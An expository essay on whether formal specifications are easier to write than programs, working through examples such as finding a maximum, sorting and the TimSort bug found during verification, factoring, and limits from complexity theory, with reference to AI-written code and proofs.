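# When it is easier to specify a correct result than to write the program, and when it is not

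## What a specification is, and the claim that it is the easier thing to write

A formal specification is a precise statement of which outputs or behaviours of a program are acceptable for which inputs. The implementation is the code that computes the output. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every input the assumptions cover, and a software tool called the verifier checks each step of the proof. Hillel Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* traces the practice to the early 1970s, when researchers began to verify programs with theorem provers and the language Euclid first let programmers write specifications into the code.

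For most of that time few people outside research used it, because proofs took so much labour. Language models have reduced that labour. According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude had written a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for a single verification project by November 2026. If a machine writes both the program and the proof, people still have to write, or at least approve, the specification. Plans to trust AI-written software often rest on the belief that this is the easier job.

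### The largest number in a list

Consider a program that finds the largest number in a list `a` and returns it as `m`. The specification is on the left, one implementation on the right:

```
SPECIFICATION                           IMPLEMENTATION

requires: a has at least one element    m = a[0]
ensures:  m occurs in a                 for each y in a:
ensures:  y <= m for every y in a           if y > m: m = y


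return m
```

The line marked "requires" is the precondition, which must be true of the input before the program runs. The two lines marked "ensures" make up the postcondition, which must be true of the output afterwards. The left side contains no loop and specifies no order for going through the list.

The postcondition needs both halves. Without "m occurs in a", a program could return a number larger than everything in the list, and without the requirement that m be at least as large as every element, it could always return the first element. Together they allow only one answer for each list, because two different numbers cannot each be at least as large as the other.

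The precondition is easy to overlook. Wayne wrote much the same specification in logical notation in *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), an issue of the newsletter Computer Things, and admitted in a footnote that it was incomplete because it left open what happens when the set is empty. An empty list has no largest number, so whoever writes the specification must either forbid empty lists, as above, or choose a result for them, such as an error message.

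### Checking one answer, and proving all of them

Anyone can check a proposed answer against the postcondition by confirming that the number is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. The answer 3 passes this check for the list [1, 3, 2], but that covers only one case. Wayne gives a faulty program that also returns 3 here. It removes the minus signs from all the numbers before picking the largest, so on [−5, 2] it would return 5, which is not in the list.

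In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) classifies the ways of using a specification by how much they cover. Tests cover the finitely many inputs somebody thought to try. Runtime checks evaluate the postcondition whenever the program runs in production, so they catch an error only when it occurs, and they slow the program down. A proof covers every input.

The proof for the loop above relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout: m occurs in the list, and no element covered so far is larger than m. The invariant holds before the first pass, when m is the first element. Each pass preserves it. If the next element y is larger than m, y becomes the new m and exceeds everything before it; otherwise m stays the same and is still at least as large as every element covered. After the last pass, the elements covered are the whole list, so the invariant is now the postcondition.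 The invariant appears in neither the specification nor the program, so somebody had to find it, and finding such statements is a large part of what makes proofs laborious.

Checking the finished proof is mechanical. Leo de Moura, who created the verifier Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that a person who relies on a Lean proof needs to trust only Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, and that other checkers can check the same proof independently. That covers the step from the assumptions to the conclusion. The assumptions belong to the trusted base, which is everything a proof takes for granted: the specification, the model of the machine, the verifier and the runtime. The proof above assumes, for instance, that no other part of the program changes the list while the loop runs. Wayne gives an example from C++, where integers have a maximum size.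 Adding three numbers in one order can give a correct result while adding them in another order gives an undefined one, so a proof that treats the two orders as equal doesn't apply to C++.

Arguments about what is easy can confuse checking one answer with showing that all answers are correct. In March 2026, in a thread titled *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* on the programmers' forum Lobsters, one reader pointed out that it is easier to check whether a number is prime than to generate a prime. Another answered that showing that an algorithm always generates primes is not necessarily easier than writing the algorithm. Both are right, because checking that one number is prime doesn't show that the algorithm will always generate primes.

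### A specification as a set of programs

The loop is only one program that meets the specification of the maximum. A programmer could also sort the list and take the last element, or split it in two, find the largest number in each half and keep the larger. A specification therefore corresponds to the set of all programs that satisfy it, and each further requirement can only shrink that set.

A complete specification accepts exactly the behaviour wanted and rejects everything else. A partial specification covers some required properties and leaves the rest open. Wayne illustrates the difference with a login system. One could prove only that it never crashes or accepts a wrong password, or also prove that it locks the account after three wrong attempts. A partial specification can be very short and still be useful. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal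 verification for clients, gives the example of Rust, whose compiler enforces the single property that a safe program will not produce memory errors. The compiler does not check whether the program otherwise does what is wanted.

Whether a specification is complete depends on what its users care about. The specification for finding the maximum determines the answer but sets no limit on time or memory, so it is incomplete for someone who needs the answer within a millisecond.

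*The Spec-Code Gap*, a short essay on the same idea, shows how adding detail to a specification shrinks the set of programs that satisfy it. A huge range of programs satisfies "Calculate the total price of an order." Adding "apply discounts before tax" rules out many of them. On an order of 100 dollars with a fixed discount of 10 dollars and a tax of 20%, the customer pays 108 dollars if the discount is applied first and 110 if the tax is. A third version also specifies the rounding and keeps shipping separate, and the client would accept any program that satisfies it.

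### The claim, as its supporters make it

Martin Kleppmann made this argument in *Prediction* (December 2025). The verified operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of program. For most software, bugs cost less than a proof like that. Language models can lower the cost of proofs, and Kleppmann thinks they suit the task especially well because the checker rejects any invalid proof a model invents, and the model has to try again. Once proofs are cheap, people can stop reviewing AI-written code, just as they do not read the machine code a compiler produces, but they will still need to review the specification.

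Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to writing the specification, and grants that specifications take expertise to read and write. He says that writing one is still "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". That is surely true, but a programmer who only wanted working software would not have written a proof. Even if Kleppmann is entirely right, the specification could still take longer to write than the program.

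In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) concedes that specifications are not always easy to write but holds that they are easier than "the optimized implementation". The claim depends on the word "optimized", because de Moura's shortcut is to use a slow and obviously correct program as the specification, then have an AI write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. For finding the maximum of a list, "sort the list and take the last element" could be the specification of an elaborate program that spreads the work over a thousand processors. The shortcut saves work only to the extent that the plain program is easier to write than the fast one, so it saves nothing when nobody needs a fast one.

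A year of easily produced proofs has borne out Kleppmann's guess about where the difficulty would move. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), practitioners at the company Runtime Verification, find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their example is a queue that several processes use at the same time. Before anyone can prove anything about it, someone has to decide whether to prove memory safety, first-in-first-out order or freedom from locks, and whether a request for memory can fail. Keles concludes that because the definitions and models need outside review, even though the proofs do not, people should stop calling software "formally verified" and say which properties of it they verified.

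### Shorter, easier to get right, easier to review

"Easier" can mean that a specification is shorter than the program, that its author is less likely to make a mistake in it, or that another person can judge it with less effort. A specification can be easier in one of these senses and not in the others, but people often treat an argument for one as an argument for all three.

Length is the simplest aspect of writing difficulty to measure. The length ratio is the length of the program divided by the length of its specification, so a ratio above 1 means that the specification is shorter. For a program that finds a maximum, the ratio is four lines to three, which is weak evidence that the specification is easier to write. The ratio is higher for tasks such as sorting, where the same few conditions can specify programs of any length. Theory sets some limits on how short a specification can be.

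A short specification can still be ambiguous or wrong. One of Lahiri's examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], some people would expect [1, 2, 3, 4] and others [1, 3, 4]. A formal specification helps here because its author has to pick one. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a specification in the verification language Dafny for a program that returns the elements common to two lists. It required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Changing "only if" to "if and only if" fixes this by requiring every shared element to appear in the result. An automated method exposed the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the altered ones. The specifications in the whole set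 are only a line or two long, for exercises any programmer could solve, yet the method found three mislabelled and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed.

Kleppmann's argument depends most on people's ability to review specifications, and the evidence on that is the least encouraging. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge specifications in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that unfold over time. Each participant saw 30 situations from a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. The possible answers were "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet it" and "invalid because blue could lose". Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have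 scored about 50%. People were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more serious mistake for a reviewer trying to catch bad specifications. People familiar with formal methods did slightly better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or decision trees made no significant difference.

The experiment used a game on a grid, which differs from a postcondition, and only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods. It also had no group that reviewed program code instead, so it is evidence against the belief that specifications are easy to review, but it cannot show whether code would have been harder. Trained readers also struggle. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study over several years of a related notation, linear temporal logic, catalogued how people misread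 it, and its subjects included researchers who knew the notation. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at the engineering company Bosch, 44% of participants found formal notation hard to understand and 34% found it easy. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, replied to Kleppmann that reviewing a specification written by an AI is no use to someone who lacks the knowledge to find its flaws.

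Concrete examples are much easier to judge. Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that shows a programmer sample inputs and outputs on which candidate programs disagree, and asks whether each is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. But a handful of examples covers very little of what a program should do, so the kind of specification people seem to review best is also the least complete.

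### Is a detailed specification just code?

In March 2026 the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez disputed that specifications save work at all, in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all. The post is about prose documents from which a coding agent is supposed to produce a whole program. Its main example is Symphony, a system that assigns tasks to coding agents, which OpenAI published with a specification, inviting readers to have an agent build their own version. Gonzalez found that the specification contained lists of database fields, formulas for retry delays and a start-up routine in pseudocode, so whoever wrote it had already written most of the program, in a notation that no computer could run.

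Gonzalez thinks this is unavoidable. A program settles many questions, and the agent has to guess the answer to any that the document leaves open. Settling them all in writing takes the same precision as code, and people who try it in English end up writing English that reads like code. Gonzalez quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who doubted that instructing machines in ordinary language would make life simpler and pointed out that mathematics had stalled for as long as it stayed verbal.

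Gonzalez also tried the recipe by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build a version of Symphony in the language Haskell from the document. The program had several bugs, and even with those fixed it made no progress on a sample task that asked only for an empty code repository. One attempt with one agent is thin evidence. The essay's other example, the data format YAML, has a longer record. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a suite of conformance tests, yet most implementations still deviate from the specification. A proof would catch that kind of failure, but a program can't be proved correct against Symphony's document, because the document is prose.

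The two sides draw opposite conclusions from how long the specification is compared with the code. Gonzalez puts the specification at one sixth of the size of OpenAI's own implementation. He argues that it is already long and still does not produce a working program, so it would have to grow, like the map in Borges's story that ends up as large as the empire. A reader in the Lobsters thread about the essay counted 3,388 lines of specification and 16,063 of code, which makes the code 4.7 times as long, and took this as proof that the specification is not the code. Another reader in the thread had cleaned up an AI-built prototype and found the code shorter than the specification it came from.

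Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, published the same year, responds to the comic strip that Gonzalez had set out to expand, though it does not name Gonzalez. The strip's point is that a specification precise enough to generate a program is code. Wayne replies that code is only one member of the set of programs that satisfy a specification, so the specification and the code are different things as long as the set has more than one member. Suppose a client asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. The request does not settle whether the tool is a website or a phone app, or whether a mile is 1.6 kilometres or 1.609. If the client dislikes the result, the request needs refining. If the client would be happy with any reasonable result, the request was sufficient, which is all a specification has to be, even if it was far from comprehensive.

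A reader in the Lobsters thread with inside knowledge of the JavaScript standard offered it as an example. The standard is detailed enough that researchers have derived working interpreters from it, and much of it resembles code. But it does not cover how to reclaim unused memory, and it describes certain data structures as plain lists, although real implementations need something much faster. The reader considered the standard simpler than a production engine and said that nobody could derive such an engine from it.

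Wayne does not think this puts programmers out of work, since in practice people who are not programmers rarely manage to write formal specifications. A footnote adds that the client must be satisfied with any implementation "within reason", which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. This condition causes no trouble between people who deal in good faith. But a verifier accepts any program that converts miles correctly, including the one that mines cryptocurrency, unless the specification says the program must do nothing else. When AI writes the code and nobody reads it, part of what Wayne covers with "within reason" has to be written into the specification, which makes it longer.

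How much longer depends on which details people would object to. Symphony's document says that after a failure the program should wait ten seconds before the first retry and double the wait each time, up to a maximum of five minutes. It gives this rule as a formula that a programmer could paste into the program. If users need exactly those delays, the specification has to be that precise, and Gonzalez is right that this part of it is effectively code. If they need only that the waits never get shorter and never exceed five minutes, then that requirement is the specification, and the formula is one of many ways to meet it. Unfortunately, a program that never waits at all also meets it.

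## Sorting a list: a specification of two conditions

Sorting has a specification of two conditions, and people often forget one of them. Call the input list `a` and the output list `b`. For a list of numbers, the specification is:

```
ensures: b[i] <= b[j]                for all positions i < j
ensures: count(v, b) = count(v, a)   for every value v
```

The order condition means that no number comes before a smaller one. The rearrangement condition means that the output contains each value as many times as the input does, where count(v, b) is the number of times v occurs in b. Sorting needs no precondition here, because an empty list is already in order.

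### Forgetting the rearrangement condition

A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 satisfies the order condition. Course slides from the University of Washington list specifying order alone as a "classic mis-specification" and illustrate it with a loop that writes 1 into the first position of an array, 2 into the second, and so on. The result has the right length and is in order, but the loop has overwritten the original data.

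Adding a requirement that a and b have the same length and the same distinct values still allows wrong outputs. For the input [9, 3, 6, 9], the output [3, 3, 6, 9] passes because it is in order and has four elements made up of threes, sixes and nines, but one of the nines has been replaced with a three. Counting how often each value occurs reveals the error, because 9 occurs twice in the input and once in the output.

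To state the condition formally, somebody has to define "count":

```
count(v, empty list)         = 0
count(v, x followed by rest) = count(v, rest) + 1   if x = v
                             = count(v, rest)       otherwise
```

This is itself a small program, and it can contain mistakes. If the author left out the "+ 1", every count would be 0, any two lists would have equal counts, and the program that returns 1, 2, 3 would pass again.

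Rearrangement is easier to define in some notations than in others. The University of Texas at Austin textbook chapter *Specifications for a Sorting Program* uses the word "Permutation" and leaves its definition to "a separate effort". Dafny has built-in multisets, which record how often each value occurs. Faria and Abreu (2023), in *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment*, could therefore write the rearrangement condition in one line, by requiring that the array have the same multiset before and after. The definition they rely on is part of Dafny, where many people use it and somebody would probably notice a mistake.

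For numbers, the two conditions determine the output completely. The first element of b has to be the smallest in a. If we remove it from both lists, the same argument applies to the rest. Faria and Abreu had to write this argument out as a lemma before Dafny could verify that [9, 3, 6, 9] comes out as [3, 6, 9, 9].

### Ties and comparison functions

Most programs sort records, such as the entries in a phone book, by one of their fields, called the key. If two people are named Smith, the order condition allows either to come first, so the specification allows more than one output. Users may care about the order of such ties. Someone who sorts their email by date and then by sender expects each sender's messages to stay in date order. A stable sort meets this expectation because it leaves records with equal keys in their original order.

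Counting cannot express stability because it ignores positions. One way to specify stability is to require that, for every key, the elements with that key form the same list in b as in a when read from left to right. This also guarantees that b is a rearrangement of a, so the requirement can replace the counting condition.

General-purpose sorting programs also let the user decide what "smaller" means, by supplying a comparison function cmp(x, y). The result is negative if x belongs before y, zero if they tie, and positive if x belongs after y. Now the specification needs preconditions. Take rock, paper and scissors, and rank each below the one that beats it. Any arrangement of the three puts some pair in the wrong order, so no program could satisfy the order condition. The full statement is:

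```
requires: cmp(x, y) and cmp(y, x) have opposite signs, or both are 0
requires: if cmp(x, y) <= 0 and cmp(y, z) <= 0, then cmp(x, z) <= 0
ensures:  cmp(b[i], b[j]) <= 0   for all positions i < j
ensures:  for every x, the elements that tie with x
          form the same list in b as in a
```

Even this assumes that cmp behaves like a mathematical function. In practice it is code, which might return different results for the same arguments, change the list, or never finish. A specification for a real programming language has to rule those out too.

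Programmers do break these preconditions. Java's sorting program detects some bad comparison functions while it runs and stops with the message "Comparison method violates its general contract!" Java's own library contained such a function in Java 8. *Tidbits #2 from JCrete 2022* (2022) explains that the library has one class for dates precise to the millisecond and a subclass precise to the nanosecond, which stores fractions of a second separately. The comparison function ignored that difference in storage, so sorting a list of dates could fail with this message.

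### A short program and a fast one

Insertion sort is about as short as the specification. It works inside the array, so b is simply the array a after the program has finished:

```
for i = 1 to n - 1:
    j = i
    while j > 0 and a[j-1] > a[j]:
        swap a[j-1] and a[j]
        j = j - 1
```

Everything to the left of position i is already in order. The inner loop moves the next element left past every larger one. It never swaps tied elements, so the sort is stable. The program has five lines, and so does the specification for numbers if one includes the definition of "count", which gives a length ratio of 1. (An even cruder program could try every rearrangement until it reached one in order.)

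Insertion sort is slow on long lists. A list of n elements in reverse order takes n(n − 1)/2 swaps, or about 500 billion for a million elements. Methods that merge sorted pieces need roughly n log₂ n comparisons, or about 20 million for a list of that length.

Tim Peters designed TimSort, one of these methods, for Python in 2002, and Joshua Bloch later translated it into Java. It divides the list into runs, which are stretches already in ascending or descending order. It reverses the descending runs, lengthens any that are too short with insertion sort, and merges neighbouring runs until only one remains. According to *JDK 6804124*, OpenJDK's proposal to adopt TimSort, it could run up to 25 times as fast as Java's previous sort on highly ordered data.

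*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) counts 505 lines of code in the Java version, excluding comments. Insertion sort meets the same specification, including stability, so the choice of program can change the length ratio from 1 to somewhere near 100, even allowing for Java being wordier than pseudocode. Nearly all the extra code is there for speed. Java sorts plain numbers with another program, which the KeY project's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017) describes as more than 3,000 lines long, with four sorting algorithms for different types and arrangements of data.

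But the specification leaves out speed, which is the reason for using TimSort. One more condition, a limit on the number of comparisons, would cover speed and exclude insertion sort. Proving that TimSort meets this condition is harder than stating it. TimSort had been in use for more than ten years before Auger, Jugé and colleagues gave what they believe was the first proof that its running time grows no faster than n log n, in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018). They also proved a finer limit, proportional to n + n log ρ, where ρ is the number of runs in the input, which explains why TimSort does well on data that are already partly in order.

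### The error in TimSort

The extra code also allowed an error that insertion sort could not have had. De Gouw and de Boer recount that their team had already verified two simpler sorting programs with KeY, a verification tool for Java, and chose TimSort as a harder challenge. The team could not prove TimSort correct because it contained an error.

The error concerned the stack where TimSort keeps the lengths of unmerged runs. Each new run goes on top. TimSort then merges runs near the top until, supposedly, every run is longer than the one above it and longer than the next two above it combined. This rule is an invariant, like the one in the loop for finding a maximum, and Java's developers used it to decide how much space to reserve for the stack. Runs normally have at least 16 elements, so the shortest four that satisfy the rule have lengths 16, 17, 34 and 52, a total of 119. A list with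 fewer than 120 elements therefore never has a fifth run waiting to be merged. Java reserved 5 places for such lists and 40 for the longest ones.

De Gouw and colleagues give an example in which the rule fails. The top of the stack is on the right:

```
120, 80, 25, 20, 30    a run of length 30 has just arrived
120, 80, 45, 30        TimSort has merged 25 and 20
```

TimSort merges 25 and 20 because 25 is less than 20 + 30. It then checks the top three runs again, finds that 80 is more than 45 + 30 and that 45 is more than 30, and stops. It does not check the 120, which now breaks the rule because it is less than 80 + 45. Runs can then be shorter than the developers had assumed, so more of them fit into a list. The team constructed a list of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 places on the stack, and the program crashed because Java had reserved only 40.

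The failed proof showed where the bug was, because KeY could establish the rule for every run except the fourth from the top. The team repaired the program by making it check four runs instead of three, then proved with KeY that the repaired version always finishes without a crash. Python adopted this repair, and Android used a slightly different one, which the team also verified.

Java's developers kept the faulty merging rule and raised the largest stack size from 40 to 49. They had raised another of the sizes from 19 to 24 after an earlier bug report. A reviewer asked in the discussion of the change, OpenJDK's *8072909* (2015), where the "new magic number 49" had come from and how anyone knew it was big enough.

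The number was too small. It rested on a lemma, proved by hand by de Gouw's team, that two neighbouring runs could never both break the rule. Auger and colleagues found a small mistake in the proof and gave a counterexample, a stack of runs with lengths 109, 83, 56, 28 and 27, in which both 109 and 83 are too short. They then built an input that needed 50 places. OpenJDK's bug record, *Execution error in Java's Timsort*, lists the problem as fixed in version 11.0.1. Auger and colleagues raised no objection to the algorithm that had been checked with KeY, and they urged Java to adopt it.

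That machine-checked proof establishes only that the program ends normally, because the postcondition of the whole program is "true". A program that left the list untouched would also pass. The team had set out to prove that the output is in order, that it is a rearrangement of the input and that the sort is stable, but they gave up on all three after they found the error. They also removed the code that reports a bad comparison function.

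Yet the specification ran to 508 lines, three more than the program. KeY verifies each of the program's internal methods separately, so each needs its own precondition and postcondition, here about run lengths and positions on the stack. These conditions describe how TimSort works, and a different sorting program would need different ones. Someone who only wants to use TimSort does not have to trust them, because KeY checks that every method meets its conditions and that every call to it respects them. The user only has to read the specification of the whole program, which is a few lines long.

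Writing the rest of the specifications and verifying all but two of the methods took the team about three person-months, much of it spent revising the specifications until the proofs succeeded. The team later redid the same proofs in about a week, using the finished specifications and an improved version of KeY.

### How long the specifications of small programs are

Faria and Abreu counted specification and proof separately for ten small verified programs in Dafny, including insertion sort. Their headline figure is that specification and proof were 1.14 times as long as code and tests. The ratio ranged from 0.27 for integer division to 4.31 for finding an Eulerian circuit, a route through a network that uses every connection exactly once and returns to its start. To compare only the program with its specification, the last column below leaves out proof and tests and gives the ratio of program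 length to specification length.

| Task | Program (lines) | Specification (lines) | Proof text (lines) | Length ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Integer division | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Power of a number | 17 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Binary search | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Insertion sort | 13 | 10 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Priority queue | 74 | 30 | 35 | 2.5 |
| Hash set | 86 | 57 | 38 | 1.5 |
| Tree set | 87 | 39 | 38 | 2.2 |
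| Stable marriage | 50 | 54 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Topological sorting | 19 | 21 | 94 | 0.9 |
| Eulerian circuit | 32 | 66 | 115 | 0.5 |
| All ten | 403 | 290 | 361 | 1.4 |

The specification is usually shorter than the program, but not by much, and in three of the ten cases it is longer. The tasks at the bottom of the table need more terms defined. For example, specifying an Eulerian circuit requires first defining a network and a route through it. A library of such definitions would presumably shorten the specification, as built-in multisets do for sorting.

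The specification for raising x to the power n is itself a slow program, which multiplies n copies of x together. The verified program gets the same answer with far fewer multiplications by repeatedly halving n. This is a very small example of de Moura's shortcut, and it works because the slow program is so simple.

The line counts only roughly indicate how much a user would have to read. Faria and Abreu count conditions on a program's internal data as specification, which raises the figures for the queue and the two sets. A user of a priority queue needs to know little more than that inserting an element adds it to the collection and that "delete the maximum" removes a largest element and returns it.

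Faria and Abreu also consider specifications harder to write than code, even though specifications can be shorter. They class writing code and tests as a basic skill, specifications and loop invariants as intermediate, and the remaining proof text as advanced. This ranking is their own judgement, informed by teaching a course to 151 master's students. They invited the 28 with the best midterm marks to verify a program of medium complexity in Dafny. Fourteen accepted and nine submitted work, but none fully met the goals. The students had only a month and little training in advanced proof techniques, so the result is better evidence of the difficulty of proofs than of specifications.

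*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger collection, with 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). Language models were asked to write a program for each specification and prove that it met the specification. Most of the tasks can be solved in under 100 lines. One task is to add two binary numbers, given as lists of zeros and ones. Its specification defines the number that such a list represents and requires the result to represent the sum of the two inputs. The model has to work out how to carry digits, because the specification doesn't cover it.

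The benchmark also measures a "spec ratio", the number of characters in the model's solution divided by the number in the specification. The solution includes the proof, so this ratio makes programs look longer relative to their specifications than they are. Bursuc and colleagues found that specification length was the weakest predictor of whether a model would succeed, so a short specification is a poor sign that a task is easy. The spec ratio was a better predictor, and solution length was better still, with longer solutions more likely to fail. Solutions could also pass the verifier with flawed specifications. In a sample of solutions that passed, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

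## Factoring a number: what theory says about short specifications

Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8051. Anyone can confirm that with a pencil in under a minute, but someone who starts from 8051 has to search for the two factors. For the task of splitting a number n into two smaller factors p and q, the specification is on the left and the simplest program, trial division, is on the right:

```
SPECIFICATION                          IMPLEMENTATION

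requires: n > 1 and n is not prime     p = 2
ensures:  p * q = n                    while n mod p != 0:
ensures:  1 < p <= q                       p = p + 1

q = n / p
```

Here "n mod p" is the remainder after dividing n by p. The condition 1 < p rules out the answer 1 × 8051. Without the precondition, somebody could give the program a prime such as 97, which has no acceptable answer, and the program would return 97 and 1.

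To factor 8051, the program tries 82 divisors, from 2 to 83. Encryption keys are often 617-digit numbers with two prime factors of about 309 digits each. Trial division would need roughly 10³⁰⁸ attempts to find those factors, but a computer can multiply them in far less than a second.

The specification has three lines and the program four, the same ratio as for finding the largest number in a list. A correct factoring program is very short but far too slow, even though factoring looks like a perfect example of a task that is easier to specify than to program. Some faster methods are also short. Fermat's method looks for a square number that exceeds n by another square. It succeeds at once for n = 8051, because 90² − 8051 = 49 = 7², so 8051 = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). It is slow when the two factors are far apart, and the methods that work best on large numbers take much more code.

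### A program can serve as a specification

If a task has exactly one right output for each input, and a program P computes it, then "the output equals what P returns" is an exact specification only a few words longer than P. The shortest exact specification of such a task is therefore never much longer than the shortest program.

In *Specifications, Programs, and Total Correctness* (1999), the computer scientist Eric Hehner goes further and holds that every program is already a specification. He defines a specification as any statement that is true or false of a computer's observed behaviour, so the instruction `x := x + y` is another way of writing that the new value of x equals the old x plus y and that y stays the same. Programming consists of replacing a specification with stricter ones until a computer can run the last one. If the clearest statement of what somebody wants is already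 a program, Hehner sees no need for another specification.

*Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a set of course notes from Northeastern University, nevertheless calls using a program as its own specification "a really bad idea". The program would be correct by definition, however badly it served its purpose, and its accidental features would become requirements. For example, trial division splits 12 into 2 × 6. If the specification were "whatever trial division returns", a program that returned 3 × 4 would be wrong, although the three-line specification above allows it.

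So the argument limits how long a specification has to be, but the specification it supplies is useful only for checking a different program. De Moura's shortcut does this by using a slow program to specify a fast one. Hehner adds that if speed matters, a program that is too slow can't be the whole specification. In Hehner's view, a promise that a program will finish eventually is worthless, because no user could ever observe that it had been broken.

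### Listing candidates and testing them

The reverse also holds under two conditions. A program must be able to test whether a proposed output satisfies the postcondition, and every permitted input must have at least one acceptable output. Then this program is correct:

```
for each possible output c, shortest first:
    if c passes the test: return c
```

A program that tries every possible output in turn and returns the first one that passes the test is two lines longer than the test. It finds a passing output after finitely many attempts. For a task with one right output per input, the shortest testable specification and the shortest program are therefore almost the same length. TimSort is around a hundred times as long as its specification only because it is far from the shortest program that sorts.

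In *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, Fuchs (1992) applied this recipe, which programmers call generate-and-test, to several textbook specifications. One defines the greatest common divisor of two numbers as a number that divides both, such that no larger number does. A program can't test this as written, because there are infinitely many larger numbers. Fuchs made it testable by adding that a divisor of a number cannot exceed the number itself. The specification for the whole-number square root needed even less change. It requires R² ≤ n < (R + 1)², so the program counts R upwards until this condition holds. For 8051 it stops at 89, because 89² is 7921 and 90² is 8100.

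Fuchs did the same for sorting by listing the rearrangements of the input and testing whether each was in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. A computer testing a billion a second would take 77 years to try them all, whereas insertion sort needs at most 190 swaps. Fuchs sped up the search by testing each rearrangement while the program was still building it. If the first two numbers are in the wrong order, the program can immediately skip all 6.4 × 10¹⁵ rearrangements that begin with them.

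In 1973, Leonid Levin described a more general way to speed up such searches. Levin's program lists programs instead of outputs, runs them all side by side and tests whatever they return. It gives each program a fixed share of the computing time, halving the share for every extra bit of program length. If a fast factoring program exists, the search will run it too, and will be slower only by a constant factor, apart from the time spent testing. A short program can therefore be as fast as any other in the mathematical sense, which ignores constant factors. But if the fast program is 1,000 characters long, at eight bits each, the factor is about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, which makes the search useless in practice.

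### How much harder finding is than checking

The remaining gap between specification and program is in running time, and the P versus NP problem is about how large that gap has to be. P contains the problems that some program can solve in a time bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the input. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Factoring is in NP because a program can check proposed factors by multiplying them, which is quick. Trial division is too slow to show that factoring is in P, since every two extra digits can multiply the number of attempts by ten.

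If P equals NP, a fast program exists for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The question was still open in late November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that even a proof that they are equal might not supply a program fast enough to be useful. A proof that they differ would not settle whether a fast factoring program exists, because nobody has shown that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP.

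Several related questions were settled in 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerned logical formulas whose clauses each have at most three parts. It held that finding values for a formula's n variables that make it true takes time exponential in n. Aaronson's confidence rose to 96% in November, when both companies proved that VP and VNP, two algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different.

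That proof concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which has a short definition. To compute it, choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. A program that follows this definition takes a few lines. But Aaronson explains that a circuit made only of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate part for every operation. The permanent therefore has a short implementation if a program with loops counts as one, but not if the implementation must be such a circuit.

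Checking the product of two such tables, or matrices, has been proved to take fewer operations than computing it. OpenAI showed that the best possible methods for multiplying tables with n rows and columns take about n^2.25 additions and multiplications. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) calls this result the answer to a "central mystery of algorithms". A check by Rūsiņš Freivalds takes only about n² operations. It tests whether A times B equals C by multiplying B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplying A by the result, and comparing that with C times the same column. A wrong C passes one test with a probability of at most one half, and twenty tests with a probability below one in a million. For n = 10,000, computing the product takes about ten times as many operations as one test, ignoring constant factors. People suspect a much larger gap for factoring,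 but nobody has proved a comparable limit there.

### Specifications that no program meets

Listing candidates fails if no program can test them. The busy beaver numbers are the standard example. In one version, B(n) is the largest number that any program of at most n characters, running without input, prints before it stops. The specification of a program that receives n and returns m = B(n) takes two lines:

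```
ensures: some program of at most n characters prints m and stops
ensures: no program of at most n characters
         prints a larger number and stops
```

B(n) has exactly one correct value for every n large enough to allow a program that prints a number, but no program can compute it for all such n. Suppose a 1,000-character program could. Adding an instruction to print B(1,000,000) + 1 would take perhaps another 50 characters. The resulting 1,050-character program would print a larger number than any program of up to a million characters can print, which is a contradiction.

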